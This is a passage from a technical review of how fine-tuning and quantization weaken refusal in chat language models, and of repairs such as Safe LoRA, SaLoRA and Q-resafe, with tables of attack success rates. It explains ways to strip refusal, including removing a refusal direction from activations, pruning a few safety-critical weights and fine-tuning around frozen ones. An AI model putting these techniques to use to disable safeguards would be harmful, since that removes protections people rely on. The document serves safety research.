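To test whether benign training also does its damage in the opening tokens, they changed the training loss to limit how much training changes those tokens. The new loss multiplies each token's gradient by a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks as the fine-tuned model gives that token more probability than the original model did. Doubling the probability cuts the factor to 0.4 for the second to fifth tokens, but only to 0.97 for later tokens. The table shows the results for the Llama chat model, which had an ASR of 1.5% before training.

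| Training data | ASR, ordinary loss | ASR, restrained opening | Task score, ordinary | Task score, restrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

Restraining the opening prevented most of the loss on summaries and queries while barely reducing task performance, which is good evidence that the damage starts there. Gemma's chat model can't be used to test this, because ordinary training on the same data raised its ASR by at most about one point.

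Training can make refusal less shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard preference training with a version that presents the examples in stages. Averaged across three models, the staged version suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens. A model with deeper refusals might withstand more change before it stops refusing, so results from Llama 2 may overstate how easily benign training weakens refusal in models with better safety training.

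### A direction for refusal

Refusal also seems to depend on a small part of what a model computes. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) describes how to find that part by subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from those for harmful ones. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction u. Removing it replaces an activation vector a with

a − (u·a)u.

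When the researchers removed the refusal direction at every layer and token, chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests largely stopped refusing. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless instructions.

Given this finding, even a very small adapter could weaken refusal. By the LoRA formula, a rank-1 adapter adds a multiple of a single trained column to a layer's output. If that column points away from u and the multiple is positive, the adapter pushes the activations away from refusal. Whether benign training produces such a column depends on the data.

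Later work has found more than one refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds a different direction for each, though the safety-related directions resemble one another. Steering a model along any of them produced a similar trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. *Minionese* (2026) summarises work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found families of directions that can control refusal, and by Zhao and colleagues, who separated a direction for recognising harm from one for refusing. A jailbroken model may therefore still detect that a request is harmful while complying with it. Fine-tuning might have the same effect, but that is conjecture.

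### Safety-critical weights

Few weights may be essential to refusal alone. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, scored every weight in the Llama 2 chat models by

|weight × gradient of the loss|,

which is a first-order estimate of how much the loss would change if the weight became zero. They calculated one score on refusals of harmful requests and another on ordinary instructions. Weights that ranked high for refusal but not for ordinary use counted as safety-critical.

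Wei and colleagues set fewer than 3% of a 7-billion-parameter model's weights to zero, choosing weights that mattered for refusal but little for ordinary tasks. The attack success rate rose to nearly 100%, while average accuracy on six ordinary tasks stayed above 50%, down from 58%. Removing small sets of directions from the weight matrices had a similar effect. When they instead removed the weights with the highest refusal scores, regardless of their role in ordinary tasks, accuracy dropped to about 35%, which indicates that many of the weights that support refusal also support ordinary tasks.

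If benign fine-tuning weakens refusal by changing these few weights, freezing them should preserve refusal. Wei and colleagues froze them while training on small samples of the Alpaca dataset.

| Share of weights frozen, most safety-critical first | ASR after 10 examples | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

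Freezing weights helped only when fine-tuning used ten examples. Fine-tuning on 100 examples removed most refusals even with two thirds of the weights frozen. Wei and colleagues suggest that training creates new routes around the frozen weights. A simpler possibility is that g has many small entries outside the frozen set, and a long enough update along them adds up to a large loss of margin. The results in the table are compatible with both explanations.

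The absolute rates call for some caution because Wei and colleagues counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success and tested only 100 requests. In the 2023 study of full fine-tuning, which used a stricter judge, one pass through Alpaca raised the same model's harmfulness rate to only 16.1%.

The weights that refusal depends on may also differ from those where rounding does the most harm. Liu and colleagues scored each layer with the same weight-based method, then measured how much safety suffered when they rounded or disturbed that layer alone. Ranking the layers by score did not consistently give the same order as ranking them by measured harm. A weight can matter greatly to refusal but be so close to a grid point that rounding hardly changes it.

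### Drift during benign fine-tuning

Measuring the training term requires following the update D as it grows. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with LoRA adapters on three chat models in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*. As reference points, they first trained one copy of each model on unsafe replies and another on preference pairs that favour safe replies. The change in weights from the original model to the unsafe copy gave a "danger direction", and the change to the safer copy gave a "safety direction". Moving a model's weights along the danger direction made it steadily less safe, and moving them along the safety direction made it safer.

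Wang and colleagues then trained the models on 5,000 harmless examples from Dolly or Alpaca and measured how far D had moved along each direction. In all six combinations of model and dataset, the weights drifted steadily along the danger direction and hardly at all along the safety direction, while a separate safety score fell. More data led to more drift. After training on 3,000 Alpaca examples, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 had moved about 8 units along one danger direction, and its safety score was 3.8. After 50,000 examples, it had moved about 12 units and scored −0.3.

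The drift might partly reflect the training method. The danger direction came from supervised fine-tuning, as did the benign training, while the safety direction came from DPO. Any two rounds of supervised fine-tuning could cause similar changes in style or format that have nothing to do with danger. A third direction, from supervised training on safe replies, would help separate the effect of the method from a shift towards danger.

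A second experiment is less open to this objection. Wang and colleagues estimated the direction in which a single training step on each harmless example would move the weights, and scored the example by its pull towards danger minus its pull towards safety. They ranked the examples by score, drew five sets of 1,000 from different parts of the ranking, and trained a fresh model on each set. The table shows the ASR for Dolly.

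| Model | Riskiest set | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Least risky set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8B | 71.3% | 29.5% | 10.2% | 7.3% | 2.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 79.8% | 57.3% | 37.5% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| Llama 2, 7B | 45.3% | 14.7% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 0.4% |

Every set used the same method, number of examples and number of trained parameters, yet the ASR differed by 45 to 75 points between the extremes. That fits the account well, because the training data determine the sign and size of g·∇L. The scores did not predict the ASR perfectly. It fell at every step from the riskiest set to the least risky in ten of the 12 combinations of model, dataset and danger direction.

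The timing of the loss fits a straight line less well. When Qwen3 trained on Dolly, its weights at first moved quickly along the danger direction, but its safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. Later the drift slowed and the score dropped below 1. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a model leaving a "safety basin", a region of weights where behaviour is stable. A threshold could also produce this pattern without any change in g. The models always picked their most probable token, so a model would keep refusing a prompt until the refusal's margin reached zero, then stop abruptly. Measuring the probability of a refusal at each checkpoint would help distinguish these explanations.

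### The explanation for quantized models

The claim of greater vulnerability depends on the interaction, which none of this evidence concerns. *Toward Safe Quantization-Aware Fine-tuning* describes an initial safety shift, which is g·E in the notation above. This shift lowers the starting margin but does not create an interaction by itself. The distorted training path can create one because it replaces D with D′.

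A rough derivation shows how. Suppose that shifting the weights by E changes the task gradient from ∇L to ∇L + KE, where K is a table of how strongly each entry of the gradient depends on each weight. Every training step on the quantized model then includes an extra push of −ηKE. If K stays roughly constant, the updates differ by about −ηTKE after T steps, which changes the margin by

−ηT g·(KE).

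Quantization changes the path that fine-tuning takes, and the change grows with longer training and larger rounding errors. It helps the adapter cancel errors that hurt the task, which may strengthen or weaken refusal. Proving that this change occurs is therefore not enough to show that quantized models become less safe, so their refusal behaviour has to be measured.

Researchers could test this account. If only the initial shift matters, a quantized model should start with a smaller margin and stay behind by the same amount throughout training. If the path matters too, the gap should widen at successive checkpoints, provided that the distortion works against refusal. In either case, eight-bit quantization should leave a much smaller gap than four-bit. However, the QLoRA scores from Chen and colleagues were nearly equal at both precisions.

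### Whether training fewer parameters preserves less safety

Chen and colleagues offer another explanation for QLoRA's high attack success rate. They argue that QLoRA adapts fewer parameters than LLM-QAT and so retains less of what the model could do before quantization, including refusing.

The algebra gives little support to this explanation. Arrange the gradient of the margin for one weight matrix as a matrix G, and let its singular values, which measure its strength in successive independent directions, be 4, 2, 2 and 1. Consider all updates of size δ, the square root of the sum of their squared entries. An unrestricted update can reduce the margin by at most

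δ√(4² + 2² + 2² + 1²) = 5δ,

and a rank-1 update by at most 4δ. Restricting the rank can lower this worst case but can never raise it. LoRA might still do more harm in practice, for example because its learning rate produces a larger update or because its usual updates lie closer to the worst case. Having fewer parameters would not be enough to explain it.

A small adapter could also repair the initial damage from rounding. In the opening example, a rank-1 update can add the required 1.0 to the margin whenever G is not zero. LLM-QAT has more freedom to correct errors across the whole model, but with either method, training on benign data does not directly target errors in refusal.

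Experiments that use LoRA to teach refusal confirm that training a small number of parameters can greatly change this behaviour. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three chat models on about 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe replies. They compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, using WildJailbreak to measure jailbreak success and MMLU to measure general knowledge.

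| Model | Jailbreak ASR before | All weights | LoRA | MMLU before | All weights | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 40.05% | 0.05% | 7.80% | 70.4% | 67.2% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 18.30% | 0.05% | 0.45% | 54.5% | 9.3% | 53.5% |
| Mistral, 7B | 56.70% | 0.00% | 7.15% | 56.8% | 6.3% | 53.4% |

Full fine-tuning nearly eliminated successful jailbreaks, but it greatly lowered the MMLU scores of Llama and Mistral, partly because those models began refusing harmless questions. LoRA achieved most of the safety gain and preserved nearly all of the models' knowledge. But with DPO on preference pairs, LoRA reduced Qwen's jailbreak rate only to 29.40%, compared with 15.95% for full fine-tuning.

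Mou and colleagues found that the LoRA adapter's update lay mostly at right angles to the main directions of the original weight matrix, and they attribute its limited interference with existing abilities to this geometry. Adapters trained on code or finance overlapped more with those directions, but this measured difference doesn't show whether such adapters interfere with refusal in particular.

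Reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering, gave a similar result. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) trained three such models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests. LoRA made them about as safe as full fine-tuning did while preserving most of their performance in mathematics, science and programming. In the 14-billion-parameter model, a rank of 1, the lowest possible, was enough. Full fine-tuning spread its changes over roughly 40 to 100 directions in most layers.

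Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain this with a simplified linear model in which safety needs few dimensions and reasoning needs many. Extra rank beyond what safety requires does damage in proportion to

excess rank / dimensions of the existing ability.

An ability spread over many dimensions therefore suffers little. They assumed that the main ability of an ordinary instruction-tuned model needs fewer dimensions, so they predicted that LoRA would lose its advantage on such a model, and their own test supported this. Mou and colleagues, however, found a clear advantage for LoRA on instruction-tuned models. The theory may be too simple, or the results may differ because of the training data and tests.

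Both groups trained on refusals, so their results do not directly show how well LoRA preserves refusal during fine-tuning on ordinary tasks. A rank-1 update that can add refusal could presumably also remove it. Among PEFT methods tested on ordinary data, IA3 had the most stable safety scores while training about 0.01% of the parameters. Prompt tuning trained fewer parameters but lowered safety. Across these methods, safety did not consistently rise or fall with the number of trained parameters.

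### A fair test of the claim

To isolate the effect of the number of trained parameters, an experiment would need to start every run from the same rounded weights. This is awkward with QLoRA and LLM-QAT, because QLoRA freezes those weights and LLM-QAT keeps rounding them as they change. Researchers could instead convert the 4-bit weights to 16 bits once, then train either all of them or adapters of rank 1, 16 and 256, without further rounding. Repeating the runs from the original 16-bit weights would show whether the effect of the number of trained parameters depends on quantization.

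The training examples, their order and the layers with adapters should also be the same. Checkpoints should be compared at the same task loss, not after the same number of steps, because some models learn more per step than others. The learning rate should be tuned separately for each method. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, found that poor choices of learning rate, batch size and number of steps often cause the safety problems that people attribute to fine-tuning itself. Better choices substantially reduced an unsafe-reply rate of 16%. If either full fine-tuning or LoRA is badly tuned, the other could therefore look safer by comparison.

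The test should use benign data and several random seeds. Besides judging the replies, researchers could record the log-odds of a refusal in the opening tokens and the size of each update. If safety improved with the number of trained parameters at equal task loss, that would be good support for Chen and colleagues' explanation. If the differences disappeared, the learning rate, the training data or the rounding would be more likely causes of QLoRA's high score.

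## Repairs that constrain the adapter

Some repairs for the loss of refusal add safe replies to the fine-tuning data, and others restrict what the adapter can change. Each repair also tests a theory about the cause. If blocking one part of the update preserves refusal while the model still learns its task, that part probably caused the loss. If refusal returns only when the model loses what it learned, the repair has merely undone the fine-tuning.

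### Mixing safe replies into the training data

The simplest repair is to add harmful requests with safe replies to the training set. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Safe LoRA* on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Adding ten safe examples to 100 harmful ones reduced the attack success rate (ASR) after LoRA training from 95.8% to 1.2%. Adding ten to the harmless Alpaca instructions reduced it from 86.7% to 80.0%, but Alpaca has about 50,000 examples, so the safe ones made up only 0.02% of the data.

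A larger share of safety data doesn't guarantee protection. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three chat models on seven tasks and mixed in random samples from three public safety datasets. Some combinations of model, task and dataset became much safer, others changed little, and some became less safe.

To find out which examples help, Zhang and colleagues separated harmful requests that a model already refused from those it answered harmfully. They paired every request with the same one-sentence refusal, so only the requests differed. Training on the requests the model had answered harmfully produced a lower ASR in all three models.

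The refusal margin from the previous section suggests why. If a model refuses with probability p, training on a refusal pushes the margin up in proportion to 1 − p. That factor is 0.02 when the model already refuses 98% of the time and 0.8 when it refuses 20% of the time, so the push is forty times as strong in the second case.

Zhang and colleagues' selection method, DataRx, ranks examples more finely. In each layer, it averages the model's activations over sample refusals and over sample harmful replies to get two reference points. A reply's score is its cosine similarity to the refusal point minus its similarity to the harmful one, averaged over the layers. DataRx selects the examples whose safe reply scores furthest above the model's own reply. With safety examples equal to 1% of the task data, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 had an average ASR of 13.7% with this selection and 59.2% with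 random selection.

The learning rate also made a large difference. Raising it from 0.00002 to 0.0002 increased the loss of safety for most tasks but generally improved task accuracy. This fits the view of Kwak and colleagues that poor settings cause much of the damage. However, a developer who tuned only for accuracy would often have chosen the more harmful setting.

### Safe LoRA step by step

Safe LoRA edits the adapter after training and needs no safety data. It does need the weights of both the chat model and an unaligned version, usually the base model. For each weight matrix with an adapter, the procedure has four steps:

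1. Subtract the base weights from the chat weights to get V.
2. Build the projection Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, which keeps the part of an update that lies along the columns of V.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity between the adapter's update D and the projected update ĈD.
4. Replace D with ĈD if the similarity is below a chosen threshold, and otherwise leave D alone.

Suppose a layer has only two weights, arranged in one column. They are 0.2 and 0.1 in the base model and 0.5 and 0.5 in the chat model, so V is (0.3, 0.4). The projection matrix has rows (0.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). The table shows this matrix applied to three possible updates, with a threshold of 0.35.

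| Update D | Projected update ĈD | Similarity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.20, −0.10) | (0.024, 0.032) | 0.18 | Replaced |
| (0.10, 0.20) | (0.132, 0.176) | 0.98 | Kept |
| (−0.15, −0.20) | (−0.15, −0.20) | 1.00 | Kept |

The update in the bottom row gets a perfect score even though it moves the chat weights halfway back to the base model. Projecting onto a line preserves movement in either direction along it, so the test cannot distinguish an update that extends safety training from one that reverses it.

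Hsu and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 with LoRA at rank 8. They measured usefulness with ROUGE-1 for dialogue summaries and with MT-Bench (scored out of 10) for the other datasets.

| Training data | ASR, LoRA | ASR, Safe LoRA | Usefulness, LoRA | Usefulness, Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 95.8% | 3.0% | 4.54 | 6.34 |
| Summaries and 100 harmful examples | 45.5% | 8.8% | 50.7% | 49.8% |
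| Summaries only | 9.7% | 3.9% | 49.6% | 51.0% |
| Alpaca | 86.7% | 6.7% | 5.06 | 5.62 |

The summaries are the best evidence that Safe LoRA can restore safety while keeping what the model learned in fine-tuning. The original model scored 34% on them, and Safe LoRA kept almost all of the improvement from fine-tuning while removing most of the added harm. For the mixed dataset, it changed only seven of the 64 adapted matrices, which suggests that a small part of the adapter caused most of the damage. Llama 3 was harder to repair. Hsu and colleagues had to project about 35% of its layers, which lowered its ASR from 20.6% to 10.3%.

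The Alpaca result probably overstates the harm that Safe LoRA prevented. The ASR counts any reply without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, and GPT-4 gave the LoRA model's replies an average harmfulness of only 2.25 on a scale from 1 to 5.

### The faster formula

The main results come from a faster formula that avoids inverting a matrix:

C = VVᵀ/‖V‖,

where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. This formula took about 9 milliseconds per layer, compared with 2.2 seconds for the exact one. But C is not a true projection, because it also changes the length of the update. In the example above, ‖V‖ is 0.5, so the replacement for the first update is (0.012, 0.016), half as long as with the exact formula.

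In a real model, the shrinkage can be much greater. For a square matrix with n rows, the average scaling factor across all directions is ‖V‖/n, which is the root-mean-square difference between the chat weights and the corresponding base weights. The weights are usually well below 0.1, so an update shrinks to almost nothing unless it lies along V's strongest directions. The threshold test does not detect this shrinkage because cosine similarity ignores length.

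Safe LoRA may therefore work mainly by switching off the adapter in a few layers. The test with 100 harmful examples fits this explanation. Hsu and colleagues projected every adapted matrix, and the repaired model scored almost the same as the original. Both had an ASR of 3.0%, and the repaired model scored 6.34 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.31 for the original. A useful control would be to delete the adapter from the layers that Safe LoRA selects and compare that model with the one Safe LoRA produces.

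The exact formula has the opposite problem. If V is square and invertible, Ĉ is the identity matrix and leaves every update unchanged. The adapted matrices in this Llama model are square, yet Hsu and colleagues report that the exact formula reduced harmfulness from 4.66 to 1.18. Either V was not invertible in practice, or numerical errors in the inversion affected the result.

### Does the difference capture safety?

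V contains everything the developer changed after pretraining, including the ability to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested whether V's strongest directions are specially connected with safety. They fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models on 20,000 mathematics examples and, separately, on 4,000 harmful replies. They then kept only the part of each update that lay along those directions.

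The share of the update that remained was about the same for useful and harmful training, and about the same as for random directions. But the part along V's strongest directions had a larger effect on behaviour, improving mathematics more after useful training and increasing harmfulness more after harmful training. The model seems to be sensitive to any change along these directions.

Ponkshe and colleagues also tried removing these directions from models trained on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples. Harmfulness fell at about the same rate as when they removed random directions, while mathematics performance fell faster. They found no sign that a safety subspace built this way could selectively filter out harm.

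These findings undermine the reasoning behind Safe LoRA more than its measured results. Switching off the adapter in the right few layers could reduce harm whatever V contains. Ponkshe and colleagues did not test choosing layers by a threshold, so the similarity scores may still help to find damaging layers.

They are also consistent with Mou and colleagues' finding that LoRA can teach refusal with little damage to other abilities. A safety adapter can avoid the directions that matter most to existing abilities even if the directions it uses aren't reserved for safety. Mou and colleagues got this result without general-purpose data, so a separate round of safety training is another possible repair.

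*CSULoRA* (2026) modifies the subspace approach by keeping the part of the update that aligns with the safety subspace and weakening the rest instead of discarding it. In tests with harmful training data, this substantially reduced the ASR while preserving most of the gain in usefulness. However, the method estimates the subspace from the same difference between chat and base weights, and according to the paper, this estimate may be noisy or include the effects of other learning.

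### Safe LoRA with task accuracy measured

A repair that weakens the adapter can score very well on a safety test, so task accuracy has to be measured too. Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured both for Safe LoRA on the four 16-bit models they had fine-tuned with LoRA. The table gives Safe LoRA's scores minus LoRA's, in percentage points, using the version of each method with the highest task accuracy.

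| Model | Mathematics: accuracy | Mathematics: harmful replies | Science: accuracy | Science: harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1B | −3.1 | −4.0 | −8.0 | −2.5 |
| Llama, 8B | −0.7 | −3.8 | −4.1 | +3.1 |
| Qwen, 4B | +6.3 | −1.5 | +1.5 | −5.8 |
| Qwen, 8B | +4.8 | −1.2 | −1.8 | +4.0 |

With Safe LoRA, the two Qwen models scored higher in mathematics and gave fewer harmful replies. But in science, both 8-billion-parameter models became less accurate and gave more harmful replies. The 95% intervals for these two increases in harm, based on 1,840 test requests, exclude zero but don't account for variation between training runs.

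Vishnubhotla and colleagues also picked the Safe LoRA version with the fewest harmful replies. For the larger Llama trained on mathematics, this version gave harmful replies to only 2.5% of requests, compared with 6.9% for the most accurate LoRA version. A test of safety alone would have favoured it, although it had learned little mathematics. Its accuracy was 49.7%, compared with 45.9% for the original model and 68.5% for LoRA.

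The choice of version explains why the table differs from the paper's summary, which describes Safe LoRA as making both Llama models safer. That is true of the versions chosen for safety, but among those chosen for accuracy, the larger Llama became more harmful after training on science and on true-or-false questions.

The smaller Qwen model trained on multiple-choice questions showed the biggest apparent improvement, with its measured rate of harmful replies falling from 48.7% to 5.8%. Most of the replies behind the higher figure were single letters misclassified as harmful, so the drop overstates how many harmful replies Safe LoRA prevented. Safe LoRA probably restored the model's ability to write sentences, which is still useful.

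### SaLoRA

*SaLoRA* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2025) constrains the adapter during training. To find out what LoRA changes inside a model, Li and colleagues first trained simple classifiers on the original Llama 2 model's activations to distinguish harmful requests with safe replies from harmless exchanges. After LoRA fine-tuning, the same classifiers lost more than 10% of their accuracy in each layer. The researchers concluded that refusal fails because the internal signals that trigger it have changed.

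They protect these signals with a fixed matrix called a safety module. For each layer, they run about 300 harmful requests with safe replies through the model and record the layer's outputs. Singular value decomposition finds the 32 directions in which these outputs are strongest. With those directions as the columns of U, the safety module is I − UUᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. The layer then computes

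h = W′x + (I − UUᵀ)BAx.

Here W′ is a slightly adjusted version of the frozen weights. The module removes whatever the adapter would add along the protected directions. For example, if the only protected direction were (0.6, 0.8) and the adapter produced (0.20, −0.10), the layer would add (0.176, −0.132).

Safe LoRA restricts selected updates to the directions that separate the chat model from its base, while SaLoRA keeps the adapter's output out of the directions that are active when the model handles harmful requests. SaLoRA does not need the base model, which some developers never publish.

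Blocking part of the output also blocks part of the training signal, so SaLoRA starts B and A from values suited to the task. It records the layer's outputs for some of the fine-tuning examples and finds their strongest directions. It then builds the starting adapter from the largest components of the original weights, with B restricted to those directions. To keep the model's behaviour unchanged at the start, it subtracts the starting adapter's contribution from the frozen weights:

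W′ = W − (I − UUᵀ)B₀A₀,

where B₀ and A₀ are the starting values. Without this initialisation, SaLoRA learned commonsense tasks less well than ordinary LoRA.

Li and colleagues trained four chat models on Alpaca and used Llama Guard 3 to classify their replies to AdvBench requests. The table shows the share of replies classified as unsafe when the adapters had rank 16.

| Model | Before training | LoRA | Safe LoRA | SaLoRA |
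|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 0.0% | 23.7% | 15.7% | 3.5% |
| Llama 2, 13B | 0.0% | 15.7% | 10.1% | 2.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 1.4% | 11.7% | 8.5% | 2.9% |
| Mistral, 7B | 47.8% | 82.5% | 63.0% | 31.7% |

SaLoRA was safer than Safe LoRA on every model, but the test favoured it because its safety module was built with requests from 70% of AdvBench and the test requests, which closely resembled them, came from the other 30%. Testing with harmful requests from a different source would better show whether the protected directions cover refusal in general.

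Safe LoRA also did much worse here than in its original tests. On Llama 2 with Alpaca, it removed only about a third of the harm LoRA had added, whereas Hsu and colleagues reported that it removed nearly all. The two groups used different judges, learning rates and adapter ranks. Li and colleagues call Safe LoRA unstable because its performance depends on its settings.

SaLoRA took only slightly longer than LoRA to train on Alpaca (2.98 hours instead of 2.95, plus 0.12 hours of preparation), but its saved adapter was twice as large. After training on commonsense questions, Llama 2 averaged 62.9% across eight tests with SaLoRA and 59.2% with LoRA at rank 16. More than half of this difference came from one test, on which LoRA scored only 32.6%.

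In an independent test, SaLoRA preserved refusals when the training data were harmless but gave little protection when some were harmful. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reports that a 3-billion-parameter Llama had a refusal rate of 99% after benign training with SaLoRA, compared with 95% with ordinary LoRA. When 5% of the examples were harmful, the ASR with SaLoRA was still 84% for Llama and 88% for a Qwen model, compared with 94 to 96% with LoRA. Training on harmful answers can evidently weaken refusal without using the directions that SaLoRA protects. Similarly, fine-tuning still removed refusals after Wei and colleagues froze the most safety-critical weights.

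### Using these repairs on a quantized model

Repairs that edit only the adapter, such as Safe LoRA, cannot fix every cause of harm in a quantized model. If rounding has already weakened refusal, even deleting the whole adapter would not restore it. Safe LoRA could also remove corrections the adapter had learned for rounding errors.

It is also unclear which weights should define the safety subspace. Le suggests that a subspace computed at full precision may no longer fit after 4-bit rounding, and proposes rebuilding it from the rounded weights. But the difference between the rounded base and chat models can distort the changes made by safety training. On a grid with steps of 0.13, a base weight of 0.60 and a chat weight of 0.62 both round to 0.65, so their difference disappears. Weights of 0.57 and 0.59 also differ by 0.02, but they round to 0.52 and 0.65, which increases the difference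 to 0.13.

The full-precision difference more accurately reflects what safety training changed, but it could still be the wrong one to use if rounding has altered which directions affect refusal. In Le's experiment, Safe LoRA with a full-precision subspace cut the ASR of a GPTQ model to 0.19%, so the mismatch didn't prevent the repair from working there. However, switching off the adapter in a few harmful layers might have worked equally well, so this result doesn't show that the subspace fitted the quantized model.

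SaLoRA's safety module should be easier to transfer, because a developer can compute it from the quantized model's own activations. The adjustment to the frozen weights is harder to transfer, because storing W′ in four bits would require rounding again. The developer could avoid this by keeping the subtracted product as a second small 16-bit adapter.

### ExSQF

*Toward Safe Quantization-Aware Fine-tuning* proposes ExSQF, a method designed specifically for quantized models. It is meant to address the two problems discussed in the previous section, an initial loss of safety from rounding and a distorted path during training. Before training, ExSQF sets the adapter's starting values by combining the rounding error with a projection based on a "safety matrix". After training, a refinement step corrects deviations in the path the weights took.

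The published abstract gives no formulas, but the starting step resembles LoftQ, whose low-rank adapter can cancel only part of the rounding error W − Ŵ. Adding a safety projection could make better use of the limited rank. If a projection P keeps k directions, then P(W − Ŵ) has rank at most k, so an adapter of rank k or higher can cancel that part of the error completely. For example, a rank-16 adapter could remove all the rounding error along 16 safety directions and leave the rest uncorrected.

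This would help only if those directions capture much of what refusal depends on, and Ponkshe and colleagues found no support for that assumption. Even so, a repair that isolates safety imperfectly can start a quantized model closer to its original behaviour.

According to the abstract, ExSQF restores safety better than competing methods, including a safety-focused method at full precision, and preserves task performance. The abstract gives no attack success rates, accuracy scores, model names or bit widths, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Comparing ExSQF with LoftQ on the same quantized model and training data would show how much the safety projection adds to ordinary correction of rounding errors. Running each method with and without the final refinement would then separate its effect from that of the starting values.

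## Repairs made during or after quantization

A repair that edits only an adapter leaves the rounded weights, and any harm the rounding did to them, unchanged. Chen and colleagues propose Q-resafe, which retrains a quantized model to reply as the original model did before quantization. Other methods account for safety when choosing how to round the weights.

### Learning from the original model's replies

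Q-resafe gives each prompt in a dataset to both the 16-bit original and the quantized copy. It labels the original's reply as preferred (y₁) and the copy's reply as rejected (y₂), so nobody has to write or rate any replies. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains the copy on these pairs. If Q₀ is the quantized model before the repair and Q is the model in training, the loss for each pair is

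−log σ(β[log(Q(y₁)/Q₀(y₁)) − log(Q(y₂)/Q₀(y₂))]),

where Q(y) is the probability the model gives to a reply and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Both ratios start at 1, which makes the loss 0.693. Chen and colleagues set β to 0.01. With that value, making the preferred reply ten times as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely lowers the loss only to 0.670. They write that this loss discourages large departures from the quantized model, but at such a small β the restraint is weak.

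A pair of responses trains refusal directly only when the original model refuses a harmful request and the quantized copy answers it. If both refuse, the copy learns little more than the original's wording. Ordinary conversation prompts include few harmful requests, so a copy trained on them must regain its refusals mostly by becoming more like the original in general.

### Which weights Q-resafe updates

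Q-resafe is meant to update only "safety-critical" weights, to avoid disturbing useful abilities. It scores each weight by |weight × gradient of the loss|, as Wei and colleagues did, and selects the top 60% by default. It recalculates the scores every 1,000 steps.

The five example weights from the opening section show what this score can miss. The gradients are the absolute values of the invented ones from the refusal-margin example.

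| Original weight | Gradient | Score | Selected | Margin lost to rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 10 | 6.20 | Yes | 0.3 |
| −0.35 | 5 | 1.75 | No | 0.2 |
| 0.08 | 6 | 0.48 | No | 0.3 |
| −0.91 | 5 | 4.55 | Yes | 0.0 |
| 0.27 | 20 | 5.40 | Yes | 0.2 |

The selection includes the weight −0.91, which rounding did not change, and omits two weights that account for half of the lost margin. This happens because the score estimates the effect of setting a weight to zero, not the harm done by rounding it. Training can still restore the margin by moving the selected weights further.

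The score also does not separate safety from other abilities. Wei and colleagues excluded weights that mattered for ordinary instructions, but Q-resafe has no such step. The 60% of weights it ranks highest may be the ones that matter most for any reply.

The listed algorithm also does not confine changes to the selected weights. Q-resafe trains a LoRA adapter and freezes some entries of its matrices A and B. Each entry of B affects a whole row of the product BA, and each entry of A affects a whole column, so an update meant for one weight also changes others in the same row or column. The paper's formula avoids this by masking BA, but the algorithm does not include that mask.

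The adapter's size is also unclear, because Chen and colleagues give a LoRA rank of 2,048 in the main text and 128 in the appendix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, rank 2,048 means 2 × 4,096 × 2,048 = 16,777,216 adapter values, as many as the matrix has weights, so the method would not be parameter-efficient before masking. Rank 128 would need 1,048,576 values, or 6.25% as many.

### Results and ablations for Q-resafe

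Chen and colleagues compared Q-resafe with supervised training and ordinary DPO on two 4-bit versions of Llama 2. All runs used the Alpaca dataset for two epochs.

| Repair | ASR, QLoRA model | ASR, LLM-QAT model | GPU hours, QLoRA model | GPU hours, LLM-QAT model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 26.9% | 12.4% | 3.4 | 8.4 |
| DPO | 2.4% | 1.5% | 3.8 | 9.6 |
| Q-resafe | 2.4% | 1.6% | 1.2 | 1.2 |

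The gain in safety came from preference training. Selecting weights saved computing time but did not lower the attack success rate (ASR) further. DPO may have beaten supervised training because it makes the better reply more likely and the quantized model's own reply less likely, whereas supervised training only does the first. However, supervised training worked better than DPO for Qwen in Mou and colleagues' jailbreak tests.

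In another test, Chen and colleagues varied the share of weights that Q-resafe updated, using UltraChat for one epoch.

| Share of weights updated | ASR | GPU hours | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.6% | 2.1 | 7.3 |
| 80% | 1.6% | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 1.2 | 7.1 |
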